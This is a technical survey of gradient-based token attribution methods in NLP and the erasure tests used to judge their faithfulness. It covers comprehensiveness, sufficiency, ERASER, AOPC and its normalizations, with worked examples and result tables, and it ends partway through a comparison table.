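# Erasure-based faithfulness tests of gradient token attributions in NLP

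## Gradient scores for tokens and what an erasure test asks

Token attribution methods explain a neural language model's output for a given text by scoring how much each token (a word or a piece of a word) contributed to it. Gradient attributions derive these scores from the model's derivatives, which take little more computation than the output itself. Their main users are developers looking for faults. If a sentiment classifier calls a film review positive because it learned in training to associate an actor's name with praise, a good attribution should put that name near the top. Erasure tests check whether attributions can be trusted to do this by deleting or masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how much the output changes.

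A check like this is necessary because the methods disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to one sentence from a film review, using a sentiment classifier built on the pretrained language model BERT. The gradient gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient-times-input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier was reacting to names would not have known what to conclude from these scores.

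### Three scores from one derivative

Nobody can differentiate with respect to a word, which is a discrete object. But the first layer of a language model replaces each token by an embedding, a vector of often several hundred numbers, and the output varies continuously with those numbers. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token $i$. From all the embeddings together the network computes one number per class, the logit $z_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities that add up to 1:

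$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The classes are labels such as "positive" and "negative" in a classifier, and all the tokens that could come next in a generative model. Let $f$ be the logit or probability to be explained.

The **gradient** score of a token is the size of the derivative of $f$ with respect to its embedding:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

The derivative is a vector with one entry for each number in the embedding, and the norm reduces it to a single score. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) borrowed the idea from image recognition and justified it with a Taylor expansion, in which $f$ is roughly linear close to the actual input and the derivatives are the coefficients of that linear function. Because a norm is never negative, the score doesn't show whether a token supports or opposes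 the output.

**Gradient-times-input** keeps the sign. It is the dot product of the embedding with the derivative:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input changes what the score measures. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the change with two investments. Suppose final capital is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, and someone has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. Yet the first investment supplied \$105,000 of the final capital and the second only \$10,000. Both rankings are right, because the gradient measures the effect of adding a dollar and gradient-times-input measures how much each investment contributed. *The elephant in the interpretability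 room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) calls the first quantity sensitivity and the second saliency.

Both scores can fail where $f$ is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, and so is its product with the input, although the whole output is due to $x$. Their remedy, **integrated gradients** (IG), averages the derivative along a straight path that starts from a baseline input $b$, often all zeros for text, and ends at the real input $x$:

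$$(x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)\, d\alpha$$

In the flat example the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, the distance is 2, and IG comes to 1. In practice a program replaces the integral by a sum over some number of steps, and with a single step and a zero baseline the formula reduces to gradient-times-input. (The choice of norm, baseline and step count affects the results.)

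The tokens' IG scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property known as completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, the rate at which $f$ changes is the sum of the tokens' contributions, so integrating each contribution along the path and adding the results gives the total change in $f$. Each IG score is therefore a share of that total, which is not true in general of the other two scores.

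### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An attribution can be plausible without being faithful. The paper's worst case is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

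An attribution can also be useful to people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is mistaken. Users would make better decisions because they could tell from the highlights when the model was correct, but every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of quality or human-annotated answers, since people who knew which tokens the model relied on would not need the attribution.

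The only remaining evidence is the model's own behavior, which erasure tests by removing tokens and measuring how the output changes. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) start from the premise that removing important tokens should reduce the model's performance more than removing random ones. The comparison with random removal is essential because removing a third of the words from almost any text will reduce performance to some extent. The two standard measures build on this idea. They are comprehensiveness (the fall in the predicted class's probability when the top-scored tokens are removed) and sufficiency (the fall when only those tokens are kept).

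In an early, almost accidental erasure test, Li and colleagues gave a simple recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The gradient scores put all the weight on the second clause, but the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. Given the second clause alone, the network confidently classified it as positive. Removing the low-scoring words had reversed the classification, so the network must have been using them. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that first derivatives are too rough for highly nonlinear models.

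Erasure tests rest on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of each other. They decline to endorse it. The claim of independence is the weak point. A separate concern, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised about images, is that the output may fall simply because the network has never seen an input with parts removed.

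### Two tokens that say the same thing

Madsen and colleagues use the text "The movie is great. I really liked it." to show how independence breaks down. Mask "great" and the second sentence still gives the sentiment away. A small function captures the situation. Let $x_1$ be 1 if "great" is present and 0 if it is absent, let $x_2$ do the same for "liked", and let the model's output be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

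The output is 1 if either token is present and 0 if neither is. Both tokens are present in the input, (1, 1), and absent in the baseline, (0, 0).

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which equals 0 at the input. By symmetry, the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is also 0. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by 1, so both scores are still 0. For IG, the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where each derivative is $1 - \alpha$. The integral of $1 - \alpha$ from 0 to 1 is 0.5, so each token gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the full output of 1.

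Erasing $x_1$ by setting it to 0 leaves the output unchanged, since $f(0,1) = 1$, and the same is true for $x_2$. Erasing both lowers the output by 1.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through the opposite case in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that classifies attribution methods by their mathematical assumptions. Their example is the product $x_1x_2$, whose output is 1 only if both tokens are present.

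| At input (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) | Either token suffices: $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | Both tokens needed: $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, each token | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient-times-input, each token | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, each token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in output, one token erased | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output, both tokens erased | 1 | 1 |

IG gives the same scores for two models that respond in opposite ways when one token is removed. In both columns, gradient-times-input exactly predicts the effect of removing one token but is wrong about removing two. These numbers are all computed correctly, but a local derivative, a share of a total and the effect of a removal are different quantities, and their values diverge once tokens interact.

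Whether an erasure test shows IG to be better than random can depend on how many tokens it erases. If the input includes a third token, "movie", that doesn't affect the first model's output, IG scores "great" and "liked" 0.5 each and "movie" 0. The gradient scores all three 0, so it can only order them by chance. If the test erases one token, the output stays at 1 under every ordering, and IG looks no better than random. If it erases two, IG removes "great" and "liked" and the output falls by 1, whereas a random pair consists of those two words only one time in three.

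The gradient's poor result in the two-token test can be read in two ways. The gradient correctly showed that small changes to any one embedding would have no effect, so one can say that the test penalized it for measuring something else. But it also gave the same score to a word the model uses and a word the model ignores, which is a real failing, whatever the reason, for someone who wants to know which words produced the output.

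Redundancy can make IG scores misleading too. *Greedy PIG*, a 2023 paper on an adaptive form of IG, proves that IG with a zero baseline gives equal scores to redundant copies of a feature, so the top-scoring features can all be copies of one another. Moving one copy into the baseline fixes this, because the remaining copies then score 0. In the example, the output doesn't change along the path from (1, 0) to (1, 1), so "liked" scores 0.

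Ancona and colleagues proved that the conflict is general. Their condition is that, for every set of $n$ features, the attribution scores in the set add up to the fall in output when those features are removed. Gradient-times-input, IG and the removal of single features all fail this condition for some $n$ unless the model behaves linearly. The example with "great" and "liked" shows why no other method could succeed. Removing either token alone leaves the output unchanged, so both scores must be 0, but removing both tokens lowers the output by 1, so the scores must also add up to 1.

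Their experiments show the effect in trained networks. When they removed pixels in order of score on a classifier of handwritten digits, the ranking by single-pixel removal changed the output faster at first, but the IG ranking had the larger effect after about 20 pixels. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods were equivalent because each word contributed to the output almost regardless of its context. How much the definitions matter therefore depends on how strongly a model combines its tokens.

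### More than one definition of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition does not say how to measure agreement with a model's reasoning, and the field has filled the gap in several ways. Sarpong and Commey list three that are not equivalent:

- Perturbation response: the output should change when the top-scored features go. This is the erasure premise.
- Functional faithfulness: the scores should add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. IG passes by construction, and in the example gradient-times-input fails, with a sum of 0 where it should be 1.
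- Causal faithfulness: a notion they trace to Jacovi and Goldberg, and for which they give no formula.

Even within the first of these, details of the test can decide which method scores better. Sarpong and Commey also describe infidelity, the average squared gap between the summed scores of the erased features and the actual change in output. Suppose a tester erases both "great" and "liked" with probability $p$, and otherwise only one of them. Gradient-times-input then has an average error of $p$, and IG has an average error of $(1-p)/4$, so IG scores better only if $p$ is above one fifth. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, path and way of removing features.

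Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, reach a similar position by distinguishing three meanings of a zero score. The strongest is that the function does not depend on the feature anywhere. A weaker one is that it does not depend on the feature near the actual input, and the weakest is that the derivative at the input is zero. Each meaning implies the next, but not the reverse. "Great" has a zero derivative at (1, 1), but the output depends on it as soon as $x_2$ moves away from 1, so it is irrelevant only in the weakest sense. Raskutti et al. advise against benchmarking methods against one another unless the methods are known to target the same notion of relevance.

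Following that advice strictly would rule out most published comparisons of gradient attributions. Bastings and colleagues accept that methods based on different definitions of importance will differ, but they point out that most are presented as faithful and as identifying the features most relevant to a prediction. An erasure test checks that claim, at least for the number of tokens it removes and the way it removes them.

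## The ERASER benchmark: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

A tester can remove tokens step by step, highest score first, and record the model's output after each step, so that the result does not depend on a single choice of how many tokens to remove. A deletion curve plots these outputs against the share of tokens removed. It falls steeply at the start if the attribution ranks the tokens the model relies on near the top. The usual way to turn this curve into a score for text comes from ERASER, a 2019 benchmark that took the idea from research on images.

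### From image regions to words

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out the procedure for image classifiers. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the square that the attribution ranked highest, and went on until they had replaced 100 squares, about 16% of the image. They summarized the curve by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in the output across the steps:

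$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Bigl(f(x) - f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the number of steps. Samek and colleagues averaged the result over 5,040 images and repeated the procedure with the squares replaced in random order. On one collection of photographs, however, replacing the squares with the largest gradients lowered the classifier's score less than replacing squares at random. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and they suggested that its gradients were a poor guide in parts of the input space that its training had not covered.

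In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) ran the test on a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. They deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero and tracked accuracy, whereas Samek and colleagues had tracked the output. Accuracy fell clearly faster when they deleted words in order of squared gradient norm than when they deleted words at random. It fell faster still when they ordered the words by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

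Arras and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, deleting the lowest-scored words first from posts that the network had misclassified. Accuracy rose with LRP, because its negative scores had identified words that were evidence against the correct topic. Gradient norms cannot be negative, so their lowest scores marked unimportant words, and deleting these had less effect than deleting random ones.

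Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used erasure to produce importance scores rather than to test them. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased that word. Some words had negative scores. For example, erasing "revelatory" from "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" helped the network correctly classify the review as negative. They also trained a second model to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the classification.

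The complementary curve starts with every part removed and adds the highest-scored parts first. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, called this insertion and paired it with deletion, again for images. They measured the area under each curve, so a good attribution has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. For a given model and input, a small area under the deletion curve corresponds to a large AOPC, because AOPC is the average fall in output, which equals the original output minus the average height of the curve.

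Petsiuk and colleagues also noticed that the replacement can itself introduce evidence. If they inserted an oval region onto a plain background, the classifier might classify it as a balloon, so for insertion they began with a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they used a constant color, because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

### How ERASER scores a ranking

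DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built the *ERASER* benchmark from seven English datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They used the word "rationale" both for these passages and for the tokens that an attribution method selects. Some of ERASER's measures test plausibility by comparing the two kinds of rationale. Its tests of faithfulness are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure the model's behavior without using the human rationales.

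Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text $x$, and let $R$ be the rationale. The class stays fixed, even if the model would predict a different one for the shortened text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(R)$$

where $x \setminus R$ is the text without the rationale. High comprehensiveness is good, because the model loses confidence without those tokens. Low sufficiency is good, because the model keeps its confidence when it has nothing else. Both can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident once the supposedly important tokens were gone. Negative sufficiency means that it was more confident with the rationale alone, which can happen if the rest of the text contained evidence for another class. Both measures remain in use: *Don't Go Breaking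 My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models after pruning some of their attention layers.

An attribution gives every token a score, so the evaluator has to decide how many tokens count as the rationale. ERASER's simplest rule takes as many as people marked on average in that dataset. That average ranges from about 1.3% of the text in Evidence Inference, a collection of articles on clinical trials, to about 27% in e-SNLI, which asks whether one short sentence follows from another. The rule is easy to apply, but a model may well use more or fewer tokens than people do. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human annotations out of faithfulness tests seems to apply here too, even though the annotations determine only the rationale's length.

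To avoid relying on a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also averaged the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, and borrowed the name AOPC for the result:

$$\text{AOPC comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl(p(x) - p(x \setminus R_k)\bigr)$$

$B$ is the set of five levels and $R_k$ is the rationale at level $k$. At $k=0$ the rationale is empty and the fall is zero, so the formula sums five falls and divides by six. The formula for sufficiency has the same form.

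The same percentage covers very different numbers of tokens in different datasets. An Evidence Inference article averages 4,761 tokens, so its top 1% is about 48 tokens. The e-SNLI average is 16 tokens, so 1% and 5% are both less than one token, and the score at those levels depends on how the program rounds.

Later papers have also changed the levels. This affects the scores because, as *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes, comprehensiveness naturally rises and sufficiency naturally falls as the rationale grows. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), which is mainly about erased text being unlike the model's training data, drops the 1% level. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses one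 to five tokens for short texts and 1 to 5% for long ones, and replaces probabilities with their logarithms. A fall from 0.10 to 0.01 is less than a third as large as a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 when measured in probabilities, but more than five times as large when measured in logarithms. Two papers can therefore report different values of "AOPC comprehensiveness" for the same model and attributions.

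### Two rankings of one text

Suppose a classifier calls a review positive with probability 0.90, and two attribution methods, A and B, rank the words differently. The table gives the probability of "positive" when the tester removes the top-ranked tokens or keeps only those, with the resulting comprehensiveness or sufficiency in brackets. (The numbers are invented.)

| Top-ranked tokens | A, removed | B, removed | A, kept | B, kept |
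|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 (0.30) | 0.85 (0.05) | 0.70 (0.20) | 0.55 (0.35) |
| 2 | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.70 (0.20) | 0.85 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.30) |
| 3 | 0.35 (0.55) | 0.30 (0.60) | 0.88 (0.02) | 0.92 (−0.02) |
| Mean score | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

A is better by both measures, with a mean comprehensiveness of 0.45 against B's 0.28 and a mean sufficiency of 0.09 against 0.21. (Including ERASER's step at $k=0$ would change the means but not their order.) A tester who used only the three-token result would conclude the opposite, because B has the higher comprehensiveness and the lower sufficiency there.

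Removing B's third token lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.30, and adding it raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.92. B's three tokens are therefore a slightly better set than A's, but B ranks the most influential one last. This greatly worsens B's averages because the first-ranked token is part of the rationale at every level and the third-ranked token at only one. Someone who reads only the top word should prefer A, but someone who highlights three words without showing their order has a small reason to prefer B.

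### What the baselines scored

DeYoung and colleagues tested three kinds of token score: simple gradients; attention, the weights with which one layer of the model combines its representations of the tokens; and LIME, which runs the model on many perturbed copies of the text and fits a simple model to the outputs. For reference, they also averaged ten runs with random scores. The table gives AOPC comprehensiveness (higher is better), then AOPC sufficiency (lower is better).

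| Dataset and task | Gradient | Attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.046 / −0.138 | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movies (sentiment) | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
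| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

Gradients beat random scores on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets. On Movies, gradients scored 0.142, random scores 0.058 and LIME 0.187. The evidence from sufficiency, where lower is better, is weaker. Gradients did much better than random scores on Movies, but they were barely ahead on e-SNLI, at 0.472 against 0.487, and slightly behind on BoolQ, FEVER and CoS-E. DeYoung and colleagues report no spread around these averages, so readers can't tell from the table whether the 0.015 gap on e-SNLI is more than noise.

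The results for Evidence Inference and BoolQ deserve less weight than the others. Their texts were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used a weaker recurrent network, which had an F1 score below 0.5 on the task (1 is perfect). Its random sufficiency was close to zero, meaning that its confidence was about the same with a random sample of tokens as with the whole document, so the choice of tokens can't make much difference.

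LIME had the best scores on both measures in the six datasets other than Evidence Inference. It has some advantage because it fits its scores to changes in the model's output when text is altered, and the tests also alter text. Zhou and Shah (2022) prove a stricter version of this point in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. Occlusion, which scores each word by the effect of removing it alone, is by construction the best possible method on two tests that remove one word at a time. The proof does not cover comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which remove more than one word at a time, but some of LIME's lead over gradients may still come from its similarity to these tests.

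### When the two measures disagree

Gradients have higher comprehensiveness than attention in all seven datasets, but attention has better sufficiency in five of them.

For example, suppose a model's output is 0.6 if the review contains "great" or "liked", plus 0.4 if it contains "funny", and the review contains all three words. One method picks "great" as the most important word and another picks "funny".

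| Rationale | Output without it | Comprehensiveness | Output with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "funny" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

"Funny" scores higher on comprehensiveness because nothing else in the text can replace it, while "great" scores higher on sufficiency because it contributes more on its own. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. They conclude that choosing a measure is not a neutral technical decision and has to be justified by what the explanation is for. A reader has reason to use comprehensiveness when they want to know which words to change to alter the decision, and sufficiency when they want a short extract that would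 have led to the same decision.

Real texts do contain tokens that can replace one another or that depend on one another. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) looked for both by moving a growing share of tokens, chosen at random, from human rationales into the rest of the text. If the tokens are redundant, sufficiency changes little, because those left in the rationale are enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness drops fast, because a single token moved into the rest of the text can restore the prediction. Tokens that only work together produce the reverse pattern. Rationales for sentiment and personal attacks were largely redundant, while those in MultiRC, where people had to combine several sentences to answer a question, were largely dependent.

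### The other gradient methods

DeYoung and colleagues tested only simple gradients, so ERASER left open how gradient-times-input and IG would perform. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) had already tested gradient-times-input by removing up to three words from each sentence that a recurrent sentiment classifier had classified correctly. Gradient-times-input scored 66% on the paper's measure of accuracy change, while the best methods scored close to 100%.

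Zhou and Shah tested the gradient norm and IG on a sentiment classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They deleted words one at a time from sentences averaging 19 words until none remained, and took the mean score over all steps. They also used beam search to look directly for the ordering with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Beam search extends many partial orderings at once, and theirs kept the best 100 at each step.

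| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Best ordering found by search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

On comprehensiveness, the gradient covers about a fifth of the distance from a random ordering to the best one found by search, IG almost three fifths and LIME about nine tenths. On sufficiency, the gradient covers roughly half the distance and IG seven eighths. The gradient probably does worse partly because its norm has no sign. A word that opposes the prediction can have a large gradient norm, and deleting it early raises the predicted class's probability, which lowers the comprehensiveness score.

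IG does not always outperform other methods. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) tested BERT classifiers on ERASER's own datasets, taking the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. On Movies, IG had a comprehensiveness of 0.26, between attention at 0.18 and LIME at 0.38. On BoolQ it scored 0.03, below attention at 0.05 and LIME at 0.09. It is unclear how far IG beat chance, because the paper reports identical random scores for the two datasets, which suggests a copying error.

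### Why scores from different models are not comparable

LIME's comprehensiveness on film reviews was 0.187 in ERASER, 0.38 in Hsia and colleagues' study and 0.682 in Zhou and Shah's. The scores differ because the studies used different classifiers, texts and removal levels, not because LIME improved. Researchers can agree on the same texts and levels, but the classifier is a harder problem, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how a model behaves on fragments of text as well as how good the attribution is.

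Hsia and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They wrapped a classifier with a detector trained to recognize whether an input was a full text, a rationale on its own, or a text with its rationale missing. Full texts went to the original classifier, so their predictions and attributions stayed the same. The wrapped model assigned full confidence to the predicted class when given only a rationale, and none when given a text without its rationale. IG's comprehensiveness rose from 0.26 to 0.83 on Movies and from 0.03 to 0.73 on BoolQ. Even random rationales scored 0.65 with the wrapper, more than LIME did without it. Ordinary models contain no such detector, but they do differ in how they respond to fragments, and those differences affect their scores.

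One such difference is the model's default answer. Carton and colleagues worked with Wikipedia comments that people had labeled as personal attacks or not, and their model predicted "no attack" when it received no text. For the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one ." the human rationale was empty, since there was nothing to mark. Because of the model's default, this empty rationale was almost perfectly sufficient and not comprehensive at all by the raw measures.

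Their correction compares each score with what happens on an empty input. They first turn sufficiency around so that higher is better, and set negative differences to zero:

$$\text{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\ p(x) - p(R)\bigr), \qquad \text{Comp}(R) = \max\bigl(0,\ p(x) - p(x \setminus R)\bigr)$$

The null difference $D = \max(0,\ p(x) - p(\varnothing))$ is the fall in probability when the model receives nothing. The normalized forms are

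$$\text{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{\text{Suff}(R) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(R) = \frac{\text{Comp}(R)}{D}$$

with both results clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Since $\text{Suff}(\varnothing) = 1 - D$, the first formula simplifies to $1 - \max(0,\ p(x)-p(R))/D$. Both measures are thus expressed as shares of the null difference.

Normalizing comprehensiveness can change how models rank. Suppose two models both start at 0.90, and on empty text the first falls to 0.20 and the second only to 0.70. If removing the rationale lowers the first model by 0.30 and the second by 0.15, the first has the higher raw comprehensiveness. But the second has the higher normalized score, because 0.15/0.20 is 0.75 and 0.30/0.70 is only 0.43.

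In Carton and colleagues' data, normalization sharply lowered the sufficiency of rationales for harmless comments. It also removed a difference in FEVER, where rationales for refuted claims had seemed more comprehensive than those for supported claims. A similar difference between negative and positive film reviews remained, so the default answer could not have caused it. These were human rationales, but the formulas also apply to tokens chosen by an attribution. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) applies them to such tokens and adds soft versions, which erase parts of a token's embedding according to the token's attribution score.

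Dividing by the null difference $D$ has two weaknesses. When the model already defaults to the predicted class, $D$ is close to zero, so small changes in probability produce large changes in the score. When removing the rationale lowers the model's confidence below its confidence on empty text, the clipped score doesn't show how far below it falls.

Another difference between models remains after this correction. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show it in *Normalized AOPC* with four small models, each with four inputs that are all present. They remove the inputs one at a time and average the fall in the model's output over the four steps.

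| Output of the model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

In the two linear models at the top, the correct attribution of each input is its weight. Removing the first model's inputs one by one, from largest weight to smallest, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second attribution scores higher only because its model relies mostly on one input. The gap is larger between the two models at the bottom, where even the worst ordering for the "and" model has a higher comprehensiveness than the best ordering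 for the "or" model. Carton and colleagues' normalization would not change any of these scores, because all four models output 1 with every input present and 0 with none, which makes the null difference 1.

Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering could reach for that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

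A perfect ordering for comprehensiveness now scores 1 for any model. They compute sufficiency by removing the lowest-scored tokens first, and a perfect ordering for it scores 0.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every ordering, which is feasible only for very short texts. On Yelp reviews of at most 12 words, Edin and colleagues found an upper limit of around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier and around 0.8 for a BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT one. For longer texts they used beam search, keeping five orderings at each step. This took about a minute on one graphics processor for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. For models trained on news articles, they had to keep 1,000 orderings before the limits settled.

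They then compared rankings before and after normalization for twelve classifiers and eight attribution methods, including gradient-times-input and IG. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings of models, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was often low. It was 0.25 for comprehensiveness on the news articles and below 0.5 for sufficiency on two sentiment datasets, though on one dataset the sufficiency ranking did not change at all. Edin and colleagues counted eleven published studies that had compared models by unnormalized AOPC, and the conclusions drawn from those comparisons need checking. Some of the studies used them to argue that a new way of training makes models easier to explain.

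When Edin and colleagues ranked attribution methods within one model, the correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99. The formula predicts this, because rescaling cannot change the order of the methods on a single text. It can change their order in an average only because it stretches the scores of some texts more than others. Edin and colleagues advise normalizing except when comparing methods on the same model, though they add that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. ERASER's comparisons of gradients with random scores use the same model within each dataset, so this objection does not apply to them. It does apply to comparisons between datasets, so the gradient's scores of 0.180 on e-SNLI and 0.142 on Movies do not show that gradients are more faithful on e-SNLI.

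## Comparative studies of attribution methods and of the tests themselves

ERASER tested only one kind of gradient score and did not compare model architectures on the same dataset. Later studies covered more scores and architectures, and some also examined whether the faithfulness measures themselves can be trusted. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating these measures as an open problem, because they rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

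### Signed and unsigned gradients on three architectures

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared attribution methods on BERT, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads text word by word) and a CNN (a convolutional network that looks for short patterns of words). They trained five copies of each model on three tasks: e-SNLI, sentiment classification of film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and sentiment classification of tweets averaging about 20 tokens.

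To measure faithfulness, they masked the top-scored tokens, from 0 to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, and measured the model's performance at each step. They then took the area under the resulting deletion curve, so lower is better. (The paper's formula describes the fall in performance, for which higher would be better, but its results fit the lower-is-better reading.) The curve measures how often the model is right, whereas comprehensiveness measures its confidence. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the curve doesn't change, because the model still gives the same answer.

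They reduced each token's vector to one number in two ways, by taking the mean of its entries or their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). For gradient-times-input, they first multiplied the gradient and the embedding entry by entry. The mean of these products is the dot product divided by the number of entries in the embedding, so it ranks tokens exactly as ordinary gradient-times-input does. The L2 norm of the products discards their signs and can give a different ranking.

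The other methods in the table alter the input. Occlusion replaces one word at a time with zeros, and Shapley sampling averages a word's effect over many random combinations of the other words. Each cell gives the area for BERT, the CNN and the LSTM, in that order.

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, mean | 38.0 / 34.3 / 38.3 | 49.3 / 49.6 / 36.0 | 39.2 / 35.7 / 37.2 |
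| Gradient, L2 | 38.0 / 34.2 / 38.3 | 49.1 / 49.0 / 36.2 | 39.3 / 35.7 / 37.2 |
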